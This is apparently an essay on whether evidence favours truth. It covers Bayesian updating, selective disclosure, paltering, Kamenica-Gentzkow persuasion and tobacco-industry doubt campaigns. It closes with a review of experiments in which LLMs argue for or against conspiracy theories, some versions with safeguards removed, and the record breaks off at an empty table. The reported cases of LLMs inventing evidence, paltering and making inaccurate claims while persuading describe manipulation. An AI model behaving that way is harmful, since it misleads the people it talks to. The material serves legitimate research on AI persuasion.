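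Independence matters because a copy of a report adds no evidence to the original. If ten websites repeat one favourable report, the patient should give the claim a probability of 0.667. If she mistakes them for ten independent reports, she will give it 0.999, and this has a 40% chance of happening when the claim is false. Francetich and Kreps's theorem doesn't require the reports to be independent, but the hearer must know how they are related.

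Alexander's hope that truth will win in the long run also depends on people's errors being independent. He compared each mind to an instrument that does slightly better than chance in a hurricane, and suggested that a thousand trustworthy people in different parts of the storm could average their readings. If each person is right 51% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority view will be right about 73% of the time. With ten thousand people, it will be right about 98% of the time. If they all get their information from the same few sources, adding people helps much less.

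Philosophers disagree about how reassuring convergence is. *Essays on Learning and Induction* explains that Bayesians whose priors satisfy the zero-probability condition are certain, by their own priors, that their disagreements will eventually disappear. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Gordon Belot objects that the convergence theorems therefore make a kind of arrogance a requirement of rationality, and that they prove less than Bayesians commonly believe. The more modest result about a single report may be more useful for understanding persuasion, since few conversations last long enough for a theorem about infinitely many reports to matter.

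### Simple errors and complicated truths

In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), Alexander raised doubts of his own. He accepted that people with unlimited time, intelligence and evidence would probably find the truth, but suggested that a little more of each can sometimes take them further from it. He used the term "epistemic traps" for questions on which the easy arguments favour the wrong answer and the hard ones favour the right answer, so that a person who studies one will move further from the right answer before getting closer to it.

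He gave his own opinions on the minimum wage as an example. At 15 he thought it obviously helped the poor, at 20 introductory economics convinced him that it put them out of work, and at 25 he read studies suggesting that it might not. At 30 he knew of a meta-analysis of 64 studies that found no harm and a review of more than 100 that found considerable harm. His opinion kept reversing as he learned more, but he doesn't say what the truth is, so we can't tell which reversals were mistakes.

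His example about congressional pay is better because it identifies a mechanism. He would pay senior US politicians $1 million a year, which he calculates would cost each American $2 and pay for itself many times over if slightly better candidates came forward. On Twitter or daytime television, he would expect to lose to anyone who asked why he wanted to enrich millionaires while single mothers starve. That question takes a few seconds to ask but several minutes to answer, so more debate of this kind could make the public more wrong.

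Pay is partly a matter of values, but factual errors can have the same advantage. Suppose a false claim takes ten seconds to make and a minute to rebut. If two speakers have equal time, five out of every six false claims will go unanswered. A hearer who reasons well could cope with this. If the speaker would have made the claims whether or not they were true, the fact that he made them has a likelihood ratio of 1, and she can ignore them until somebody supports them. A less careful hearer may assume that an unanswered claim has no answer, so the truth advantage depends on the hearer knowing how easy it is to make claims.

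Alexander's most ambitious case is socialism in Britain around 1900. Intellectuals overwhelmingly supported it, and he says the first good arguments against it, from Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, came a quarter of a century later. Many less educated people opposed it out of loyalty to king, God and tradition. If these opponents were right, as Alexander assumes, the best-informed people had reasoned their way to the wrong conclusion.

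This is compatible with the Bayesian result, which allows evidence to mislead careful people some of the time. Alexander also chose his cases because he thought argument had failed in them, so they don't show how often it fails. They do count against the first premise if it means true claims have better evidence at every moment. The premise is more plausible as a claim about averages over many questions, or about what people would find if they kept looking. Alexander's remedies fit this reading. He recommends trying policies in small areas first, which produces new evidence, and leaving unpopular ideas alone for a while so that their defenders can improve them. He notes that the Sun-centred theory of the solar system explained less than its rival for some time and survived because people tolerated it.

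### Hearers who resist evidence

Alexander describes a study in which correcting people generally didn't backfire. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had reported a backfire effect, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood had failed to reproduce it, and all four then ran this larger study together. The result supports the second premise, which people sometimes doubt because they think facts make partisans hold their views more firmly. But people can move in the right direction and still move much less than the evidence warrants.

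Lasting disagreement doesn't show that people respond irrationally to evidence, since even ideal reasoners can keep disagreeing over shared evidence. The political scientist John Bullock adds that although most partisans aren't Bayesians, their reactions to new information are surprisingly close to the Bayesian ideal.

Evidence can also favour truth among hearers who fall well short of that ideal. In the single-report example, the truth advantage is the difference in how often favourable reports turn up (0.8 − 0.4) multiplied by the difference between the hearer's two possible credences (0.667 − 0.25). It stays positive as long as a favourable report leaves her more confident than an unfavourable one does. If she is stubborn and her log odds move only half as far, the truth advantage is still about 0.09.

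A hearer who wants the claim to be true may be worse off. Suppose she gives favourable reports their full weight and finds an excuse to ignore every unfavourable one. After one report, her expected credence is 0.63 if the claim is true and 0.57 if it is false, so truth keeps a slight advantage, but her confidence has risen in both cases. After ten reports, she has typically seen four favourable ones and reached 0.94 if the claim is false, and seen eight and reached nearly 1 if it is true. With enough reports, she becomes certain of the claim either way. More evidence eventually removes the truth advantage for her but increases it for the stubborn hearer, so resisting only unfavourable evidence is more damaging than resisting evidence in general.

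### Practices that nobody can explain

Alexander's other doubt is about things people do for good reasons they can't state. As a psychiatrist, he can easily argue autistic patients into admitting that they have no good reason for their repetitive movements (stimming). The patients then avoid the psychiatrists who win this argument, and according to some neurological theories the movements do help them. The psychiatrists had the better arguments but were probably wrong, because the patients' evidence was a feeling of relief that they couldn't put into words.

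Alexander took the idea from *The Secret of Our Success*, Joseph Henrich's book about cultural evolution. Alexander's *Book Review* describes the many steps by which hunters in Tierra del Fuego make an arrow, including which animal's sinews they use to attach the feathers. If clever individuals had worked all this out by reasoning, he argues, clever European explorers should have been able to do the same. Henrich's discussion of manioc, a root that contains cyanide, is more worrying. A mother who doubted the traditional way of preparing it could find a quicker method that removed the bitter taste but left cyanide in the root, and her family might not show signs of poisoning for years. If she had argued with her grandmother about whether the extra steps were necessary, she would probably have won.

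These cases count against relying on explicit argument more than against relying on evidence. If a community has prepared manioc in one way for generations and stayed healthy, that is evidence that the method is safe, and the mother should weigh it even if no one can explain the chemistry. Many harmful customs have also lasted for generations, so survival is weaker evidence for some traditions than for others. Alexander similarly denies that rationality requires people to justify everything they do, and advises them to try to understand a tradition before discarding it.

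The reply saves the theorem but weakens the claim about persuasion, because Bayes's rule applies to everything a hearer has observed, and a debate includes only what somebody can put into words. Argument will favour truth least, and may favour falsehood, where most of the evidence for the truth is hard to state.

### Methods that favour one side

The third premise is too strong as it stands. A warning about floods may frighten people more when the river is rising, which gives fear a small truth advantage. One could answer, as Alexander does about force, that this advantage comes from evidence, since the listeners can see the river. But other methods may favour falsehood. A speaker who doesn't care about accuracy can choose the most charming story, as Plato's cook chooses the tastiest food, while an honest rival has to stick to what happened. The argument only needs every other method to have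 a smaller truth advantage than evidence has, not one of exactly zero.

Davis Kingsley warns on LessWrong that a method can favour the wrong side, and the warning also applies to debate. A procedure that takes many hours favours people with free time, and a rule against showing emotion favours people whom the subject doesn't upset. Neither advantage has much to do with who is right. Each side also has a reason to call for the procedures that suit it, and may sincerely believe that those procedures serve the truth.

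Even a method that favours truth need not favour the person who uses it. In Alexander's parable, a psychiatrist named Sally has a patient who believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. They agree to both take a drug that cures delusions, each expecting it to cure the other. Alexander adds that half the time, the drug cures Sally. Someone who proposes a fair debate because she is sure she will win is in the same position. If she would accept the method only on questions where it supports her, she is using it as another way to win.

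### Judging practices by the true beliefs they produce

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a more general way to judge methods of persuasion before Alexander did. His *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999) evaluates social practices, including ways of arguing, by how well they foster knowledge, which he equates here with true belief. He calls this approach veritistic, from the Latin for truth. *Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2000) extends it to editors, publishers and communication technologies.

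In a companion article, *Social Epistemology*, Goldman (1999) illustrates the measure with someone whose credence in a claim rises from 0.40 to 0.80. He counts the change as a gain if the claim is true and as a loss if it is false. A good practice produces gains on average. He rejects agreement as the goal, because a community that agrees the Earth is flat has achieved nothing intellectually. He had already proved a version of the Bayesian result with the mathematician Moshe Shaked, and he applies it to testimony. Hearers will gain on average from listening if they know how likely a speaker is to say something when it is true and when it is false, though he admits that these likelihoods are hard to know.

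Goldman's standard can rank methods differently from the truth advantage. The doctor in the earlier example convinced 50 patients in 100 when her drug worked and 20 when it didn't, while the salesman convinced 60 either way. Count a patient as right if she is convinced about a drug that works or unconvinced about one that doesn't. If half of all drugs work, the doctor leaves 65 patients in 100 right and the salesman 50. If nine in ten work, she leaves 53 right and he leaves 58. The salesman does better whenever more than 80% of drugs work. But his results depend on whoever kept the useless drugs off the market, and if that person's standards slip, he will convince just as many patients about the useless drugs.

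Goldman's critics also ask whether a true belief is worth the same however a person came by it. *Truth and weak knowledge in Goldman's veritistic social epistemology* (2009) objects that treating any true belief as knowledge can separate knowledge entirely from what makes it valuable. A patient whom the salesman frightened into a true belief has no more reason to hold it than she had before, and the next salesman may frighten her out of it. Goldman can reply that justification often matters because it leads to truth, and that a practice which leaves beliefs this fragile will score badly over a longer period. That reply requires following the patients after the conversation, including those who heard about useless drugs.

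## How true statements can lead to false conclusions

Evidence favours truth on average if the hearer knows how likely she would be to see each report if the claim were true and if it were false. When a salesman picks the reports, those probabilities depend on how he picks them. A hearer who misjudges how he picks them can become confident of something false even though every report she saw was true.

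Suppose ten teams each run an honest study of a drug that does nothing. Such a study has a one-in-three chance of favouring a drug that doesn't work and a two-in-three chance of favouring one that does. Three of the studies favour the drug and seven go against it. A salesman shows a patient the three favourable studies and doesn't mention the other seven. Before seeing them, she has a credence of 0.5 that the drug works.

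If she takes the studies at face value, each has a likelihood ratio of 2. Together they multiply her odds by 8, and her credence rises to 0.89. But suppose she knows that there were ten studies and that he shows people every favourable one. She can then work out that the other seven went against the drug, and each of those has a ratio of 1/2. The combined ratio is 2³ × (1/2)⁷, or 1/16, so her credence falls to 0.06.

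Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, uses the same probabilities in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* for a coin that favours either heads or tails. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the right credence that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. It would be 0.89 if she had chosen those three flips before tossing the coin, but 0.06 if she reports every head and no tails.

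A patient often won't know how many studies there were. Three favourable studies out of six would leave her credence at 0.5. Suppose instead that the salesman shows her three favourable studies, and she assumes he is showing every favourable one he has. If she thinks it equally likely that he had three studies or ten in total, her credence should be about 0.51.

Selective disclosure, which means reporting only the true findings that help one's case, can remove nearly all of the truth advantage. Suppose the salesman always has ten studies to choose from and shows up to three favourable ones. A patient who takes them at face value will have, on average, a credence of 0.89 that the drug works if it does and 0.85 if it doesn't, a truth advantage of about 0.04. If she saw all ten studies, the advantage would be about 0.61.

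### Arguments written backwards

In another essay, *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever box's owner pays him more. Box B's owner pays more, so the arguer writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page and fills the space above with every sign that favours box B. A curious inquirer lists the signs on both boxes before writing down a probability. Her conclusion depended on the signs, while his depended only on who paid more, so the fact that he reached it is evidence about the owners' bids and perhaps nothing else.

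dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replies that it is harder to argue convincingly for something false, so a convincing argument is still some evidence even if its author chose the conclusion first. The drug example supports this reply but shows how weak the evidence can be. A salesman with ten studies can find three favourable ones 99.7% of the time if the drug works and 70% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.42, which should take the patient from 0.5 to 0.59. If he has twenty studies to choose from, the ratio is only 1.02. A clever arguer's case is therefore worth less the more material he had to choose from.

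Yudkowsky also warns against using his point to dismiss any argument one dislikes. If the world's cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. Someone who already knows the best arguments for her own side has no reason to think an opponent is hiding others from her, so she should give his facts their ordinary weight. One-sided evidence is most likely to mislead someone who is new to a question and hears nothing from the other side.

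Yudkowsky is stricter with speakers. In *A Rational Argument*, a campaign manager's candidate does better than his opponents on 15 of the 16 questions in a newspaper questionnaire. The other question is whether the candidate has ever been a supervillain. Yudkowsky thinks the manager has already gone wrong if he checks whether the answers are favourable before deciding to publish them, and that nobody can build an honest rational argument for a conclusion fixed in advance.

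That seems too strong for arguments that a hearer can check completely. A mathematical proof is just as good even if someone paid the mathematician to look for it. How a speaker found his argument matters when the hearer has to guess what he left out, as with most evidence about drugs and candidates.

### Paltering

A patient asks a drug salesman whether his product damages the liver. He replies that nobody in the company's trial had any liver damage. This is true, but the trial lasted two weeks and he knows the damage takes months to appear. She assumes he wouldn't have mentioned the trial unless it could settle her question, so she concludes that the drug doesn't damage the liver. The philosopher Paul Grice gave a general account of such inferences, in which listeners expect a speaker's remarks to be relevant and as informative as the conversation requires.

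The salesman is paltering. A two-week trial would find no damage whether or not the drug is harmful, so its result has a likelihood ratio close to 1. He relies on her giving it much more weight than that, so his answer is manipulative even though it is accurate. A rule against false statements wouldn't stop him or an LLM that answered in the same way.

A speaker who discloses only some of the evidence is paltering (misleading with true statements) if he intends the hearer to think she has seen all of it, but not if he selects openly, as a defence lawyer does.

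### When silence counts against the speaker

Under some conditions, a hearer's suspicion is enough to bring out all the facts. Suppose a drug prevents 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 strokes per 100 patients, and a patient considers each number equally likely. The seller knows the number and can prove it. If no seller disclosed anything, the patient would assume the average, 2, so sellers whose drugs prevent 3 or 4 strokes would do better by disclosing. Once they do, the patient can take silence to mean 0, 1 or 2, with an average of 1, so a seller whose drug prevents 2 should disclose as well. That leaves 0 and 1, and a seller whose drug prevents 1 now has a reason to disclose. Only a seller whose drug prevents no strokes gains nothing by disclosing, so the patient can infer that a silent seller's drug doesn't work.

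In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a general version for a salesman who earns more commission the more a buyer purchases. He can hide any of his data but can't misreport it. Since he can always show everything, he will hide something only if this leaves the buyer at least as optimistic as the full facts would. She is therefore never too pessimistic. But a buyer who understands his strategy can't be too optimistic on average, so she can't ever be too optimistic either. She must therefore learn everything that matters to her purchase from his report.

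The result depends on several assumptions:

- The speaker can't make false reports.
- The hearer knows what he could have shown her, so she notices when he withholds something.
- He can show facts, and she can take them in, at no cost.
- She knows which conclusion he wants her to reach.
- She is sceptical enough to assume the worst about whatever he hides.

If sellers could forge results, every seller would claim that its drug prevents 4 strokes, and the patient would learn nothing from the claim. Milgrom suggests that product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws might prevent this. Such a law can be useful even if it lets sellers stay silent, because it gives a seller with a good drug a way to prove that the drug is good.

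*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose test is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result can then stay silent and look the same as one whose test was inconclusive. Suppose half of all drugs work, 80% of tests are conclusive, and sellers report only good results. Silence should lower a patient's credence that the drug works from 0.5 to 0.17, whereas a published bad result would lower it to 0. Even if she reasons perfectly, withholding bad results reduces the truth advantage from 0.80 to 0.67.

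When people can't read everything, it matters who chooses what they read. Milgrom considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows her the most favourable ones. In the example of the ten studies, a patient who can read only three gets a truth advantage of about 0.17 if the salesman picks them and she knows it, and about 0.28 if she picks them at random.

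A hearer may also be unsure whether the speaker is biased. *Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) models an adviser who can hide arguments but can't invent them, and a client who doesn't know how many arguments there are. An honest adviser reveals all of them. A biased one reveals every argument for his side, but usually some against it too, because an honest adviser would rarely have arguments on only one side. Dziuda gives the real example of an advertisement in which the seller of the software dBase IV admitted that it cost more than competing products and handled errors less well.

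Admitting a weakness is therefore poor evidence of honesty. In Dziuda's model, the client usually bases her decision only on the number of arguments for the adviser's side, since she can't infer from the opposing arguments he concedes how many others he has hidden. A biased adviser exaggerates more when she expects more honesty. She may even do better with an adviser who knows less, if she has a clearer idea of how many arguments he should have.

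### Do people notice what is missing?

People sometimes become less confident in a claim after hearing weak evidence for it, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. If a prosecutor's whole case is one witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may wonder why there is nothing better and lean towards innocence. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) tested whether people react this way because they expect a persuader to show their strongest evidence.

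One experiment used a game in which two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, and a judge can't. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the average length is more than five inches, and the other wins if she decides it is less. Each may show her one stick. Participants first said which stick they would expect each contestant to show. They then played the judge, and used a slider to mark their belief about the average length after seeing a stick.

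A six-inch stick is weak evidence when the contestant arguing for "longer" shows it, as is a four-inch stick when his opponent does. Of the 723 participants, 67% had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these participants saw weak evidence, their average belief in the contestant's conclusion fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other participants' average stayed at 50.1.

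The sceptical participants were right to lower their belief, and probably should have lowered it further. If the lengths are random whole numbers and the contestant always shows his longest stick, a six-inch stick leaves about a 3% chance that the average is above five. Some participants may have been unsure that he would show his longest stick, which would justify a smaller change.

This gives Milgrom's result some support, since many participants allowed for what the speaker could have shown. But a third of participants didn't expect to be shown the strongest evidence, and the game made scepticism unusually easy because participants knew what each contestant wanted, how many sticks there were and how long a stick could be. A patient listening to a salesman may know none of the equivalent facts. Barnett and colleagues also measured people's expectations without changing them, so another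 difference between the groups, such as attention, could explain the result. They add that a speaker who anticipates this suspicion might avoid his strongest argument to seem neutral.

### An investigation designed to persuade

A speaker can gain from choosing which evidence to gather, even if he reports everything he finds and the hearer knows exactly what he is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. He and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome of his investigation, but he decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the experts.

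With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. With a perfect one, she would convict the guilty 30%. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. He might, for instance, find out only whether the defendant owned a coat like the burglar's. Of 100 defendants, this implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge's credence for each of these 60 is exactly 0.5, so she convicts them all. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when she is indifferent. The prosecutor could make sure of it by implicating slightly fewer innocent people.)

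| Investigation | Convicted, out of 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge is right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without listening. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants, even though the judge reasons correctly.

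The evidence still favours truth in this example. The judge's average credence in guilt is 0.5 for guilty defendants and 0.21 for innocent ones, a truth advantage of 0.29. Bayes's rule guarantees that her credences improve on average, but not that her verdicts do. The prosecutor gives her just enough information to make her convict, and giving her any more would reduce the number of convictions.

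A judge who demands stronger evidence does better. If she convicted only when she was at least 90% sure of guilt, the prosecutor's best investigation would lead to about 33 convictions in 100 cases, and about 97 of the 100 verdicts would be correct. But he would have to know her standard before he designed the investigation, and be able to run one that accurate.

The number of convictions is weak evidence of the quality of the investigations. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) imagines a new prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all designed their investigations to maximise convictions, half of those convicted were guilty and everyone acquitted was innocent, so 20% of all defendants were guilty. If the investigations were perfect, 40% of all defendants were guilty.

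Rules against hiding evidence don't solve this problem. The US Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Kamenica and Gentzkow use this duty to justify their assumption that the prosecutor reports whatever he finds. The duty stops him from hiding a test result, but doesn't make him run a better test. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that letting him hide results would change nothing, provided that he can't fake them and the judge knows which investigation he ran. She would be suspicious if he withheld a result, so he would have to disclose it, as in Milgrom's model.

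The prosecutor knows the judge's starting credence and her standard of proof, and can choose how often his investigation misleads her. Few real persuaders have this much knowledge and control. Kamenica and Gentzkow treat his gain as an upper limit on what speakers who are less able to commit themselves in advance could achieve.

### The tobacco industry

Kamenica and Gentzkow's real examples include tobacco companies that commission outside studies of the health effects of smoking. The companies may find it hard to suppress or distort the results afterwards, but they can limit how precise the studies are.

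For decades, the tobacco industry had used real research to create doubt. After studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, the main US manufacturers published a newspaper advertisement in January 1954 that questioned the link and promised to fund research. Their new research committee publicised findings that cast doubt on the link and paid for work on other possible causes of cancer. Much of this work was sound, but an accurate study of an occupational cause of lung cancer can still leave smokers less worried about cigarettes than they should be.

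James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner modelled this strategy in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020). In their model, scientists test which of two options works better, share their results and update by Bayes's rule. Policymakers run no tests, but hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist. The propagandist passes on only the real studies in which the better option happened to do worse, so he doesn't need to invent results or pay for research. Policymakers can become confident that the worse option is better even as the scientists reach the correct conclusion.

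The propagandist does better when studies are small, because small studies are wrong more often. Suppose an old treatment works for 50% of patients and a new one for 55%. A trial of the new treatment on 10 patients has a 26% chance of showing a success rate below 50%. With 100 patients the chance is about 13%, and with 1,000 it is less than 0.1%. So if scientists divide 1,000 patients among 100 trials of 10, the propagandist will have about 26 misleading results to pass on, whereas a single trial of all 1,000 would almost certainly give him none.

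In Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner's model, policymakers treat the propagandist's studies like any others. If they knew how he selected the studies, they could discount them, as the patient did when she knew about all ten studies. The model shows that selection alone can mislead people who don't make this correction. It can't show how much of the public's doubt about smoking came from selection, because the tobacco companies also made false statements. In 2006, a US federal judge ruled that they had defrauded the public about the dangers of smoking.

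### Cheaper fact-checking

When facts become easier to check, speakers may change what they disclose. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026) model a speaker who addresses a large audience. Each listener can find out the truth at a cost, which is lower for some than for others. Lukyanov and Safaryan conclude that when this cost falls, the speaker's best public message becomes less informative. They explain that bold claims invite scrutiny, so the speaker prefers to be vague.

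The paper's own model gives good reasons to doubt this. A listener with credence *c* gains *c* × (1 − *c*) from checking, which is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9, so a message that leaves people unsure gives them more reason to check than a bold one does. The speaker's payoff formula also implies that, in the basic version of the model, she does best by revealing everything, however easy or hard it is to check. Making checking easier therefore can't make her message less informative.

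Lukyanov and Safaryan find that the effect could go either way in a version where the speaker can only show hard evidence or stay silent. They recover their main result by adding an unverifiable message, but they only sketch the proof. They also cite a 2023 model by Matysková and Montes in which a speaker with a single listener may reveal more to keep the listener from investigating.

The more general worry that outside information can backfire has better support. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, consider speakers who must pay to disclose facts that a hearer can verify. Under some conditions, a speaker discloses less when he expects the hearer to learn more from elsewhere. A company might not pay to publish a safety study if it expects an independent reviewer to test the product anyway. The hearer can lose more from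 the company's silence than she gains from the reviewer. If hiding or falsifying information is costly instead, Kartik and colleagues find that better outside information doesn't leave the hearer worse off in this way.

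## What experiments with AI persuaders show

Measuring a truth advantage directly requires a persuader who will argue for either true or false claims, assigned at random. Doctors and salesmen rarely agree to do this, and people often argue badly for things they don't believe. An LLM will usually argue for whichever side it is told to, in thousands of conversations that can all be studied from transcripts. The ideal experiment would also use questions with known answers and find out what people would have believed without the conversation. Some experiments come close to this ideal, while others can't measure a truth advantage but help explain why LLMs persuade people.

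### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 then chatted with an LLM, typically for five to ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the LLM to argue for or against the theory. In three of the studies, they also allowed it to invent evidence, whichever side it argued.

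Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Belief in the conspiracy theory rose by an average of 13.6 points when the model promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. Study 2 used the ordinary GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it promoted the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o agreed with him and gave him made-up evidence.

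Neither study found a significant difference between promoting and debunking. The 95% confidence interval in Study 1 runs from a 1-point advantage for debunking to a 4-point advantage for promotion, and in Study 2 from a 3.6-point advantage for debunking to a 1.7-point advantage for promotion. Truth may therefore have had a small average advantage or disadvantage, but not a large one.

Debunking produced more of the largest changes. In Study 1, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the LLM argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage where people change their minds a lot. The rating scale could explain part of the difference. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise.

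Participants in the first two studies also rated the LLM more highly when it misled them. In Study 1 they rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5 when it promoted the theory and 3.84 when it debunked it. They also said the promoting AI gave them more new information, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. Costello and colleagues are inconsistent about this preference. They report it in their abstract and discussion, but a passage that pools all four studies gives higher ratings for the debunking AI. The detailed figures for Studies 1 and 2 support the abstract. People had chosen theories they found partly credible, so they may simply have preferred an AI that agreed with them.

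An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so an LLM that argued against a theory was nearly always arguing for the truth. In Study 2, 22.8% of the LLM's claims in favour of the theories were false, compared with 4.5% of its claims against them. Persuading people with invented facts is manipulation, not persuasion by evidence. The first two studies therefore compare mostly honest evidence for truths with a mixture of honest and invented evidence for falsehoods. They show that honest evidence gives a persuader little or no advantage over one who is free to lie, but they leave open whether honest evidence works better for truths than for falsehoods.

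### Facts persuade, including false ones

A much larger set of experiments on political opinions helps explain why invented evidence works so well. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 LLMs talk to 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. Each LLM argued for an assigned position. The researchers then measured people's agreement with that position on a scale of 0 to 100 and compared it with a control group's.

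They also randomly assigned each LLM one of eight strategies. An LLM told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.34 points. An LLM told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points, the largest effect of any strategy. Appealing to people's moral values worked less well than giving the LLM no strategy. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people have worried about, added less than half a point on average.

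Hackenburg and colleagues attribute these results to information density, the number of checkable factual claims an LLM makes in a conversation. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions they tested. They randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so something else about a fact-filled conversation, such as an air of expertise, could explain some of the effect.

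Many of the claims were wrong, which makes this result less encouraging for anyone who thinks people respond to evidence. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

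When told to concentrate on facts, GPT-4o gave people more true claims, even though a lower percentage of its claims were accurate. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. At the accuracy rates above, that is roughly 16 true claims and 10 false ones, instead of at most 8 true and 2 false. People had no quick way to tell the true claims from the false ones.

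Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the false claims contributed to persuasion by telling one LLM to use fabricated information. The LLM became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test is weak. Across all their conditions, the number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. False claims seem to have persuaded people because they looked like facts, and true ones worked about as well.

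The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy also depends on how a developer makes a model more persuasive. One method generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and picked the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. In open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2. But among open-source models given the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined every feature that increased persuasion, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with an average across their conditions of 9.4 points, with 16% inaccurate.

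None of this measures a truth advantage, because a policy isn't true or false. The same limit applies to *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), which used LLMs to change support for presidential candidates. Costello and colleagues cite it as further evidence that LLMs persuade mainly by supplying relevant facts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. That shows how strong AI persuaders have become, but a donation isn't true or false either.

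### Restricting an AI to accurate claims

If people can't tell true claims from false ones during a conversation, someone else might remove the false ones. In Study 3, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful claims, an instruction they call a truth constraint. When it promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were false dropped from 22.8% to 5.9%. Promotion now raised belief by only 4.55 points, while debunking still lowered it by 10.98, a truth advantage of about 6.4 points. The first two studies had found no such advantage.

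The effect fell from 11.9 points in Study 2 to 4.55, partly because GPT-4o didn't always argue for the theory it was supposed to promote. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often presenting accurate facts first and then arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When GPT-4o did try to promote the theory, the effect was roughly 7.6 points, about 64% of the effect in Study 2. Weaker arguments therefore account for about 4 points of the overall drop, and GPT-4o's failure to make the case at all accounts for about 3.

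Costello and colleagues also compared only those conversations in which GPT-4o promoted the theory, or would have done if asked. Debunking still had the larger effect, by 3.1 points (confidence interval 0.1 to 6.1). Because this comparison leaves out the LLM's refusals, it is their closest estimate of the truth advantage of evidence itself. It supports the premise that true claims have better evidence available, since GPT-4o argued less well for conspiracy theories when it couldn't make things up. But the interval nearly includes zero, and Costello and colleagues treat all of Study 3 as exploratory because they didn't register its analysis in advance. They also recruited its participants separately, and these were on average about 11 years younger than those in Study 2. Debunking worked about as well in both groups, though, so the younger participants probably weren't just harder to persuade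 in general.

The remaining promotion effect looks like the result of paltering. GPT-4o could mention a suspicious fact and leave out the context that explained it. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose by 11.5 points in Study 2 and by 5.1 in Study 3. The difference suggests that the instruction did more than remove false claims. It may also have led GPT-4o to add context or argue less forcefully, but the study wasn't designed to separate these effects.

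Study 4 paired each of 1,272 people with one of four models, all among the most advanced at the time. The models had their usual safeguards, and the researchers again gave them permission to invent evidence. Three of the four promoted conspiracy theories in most conversations. The table compares their results with GPT-4o's.

| Model | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting |
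|---|---|---|---|
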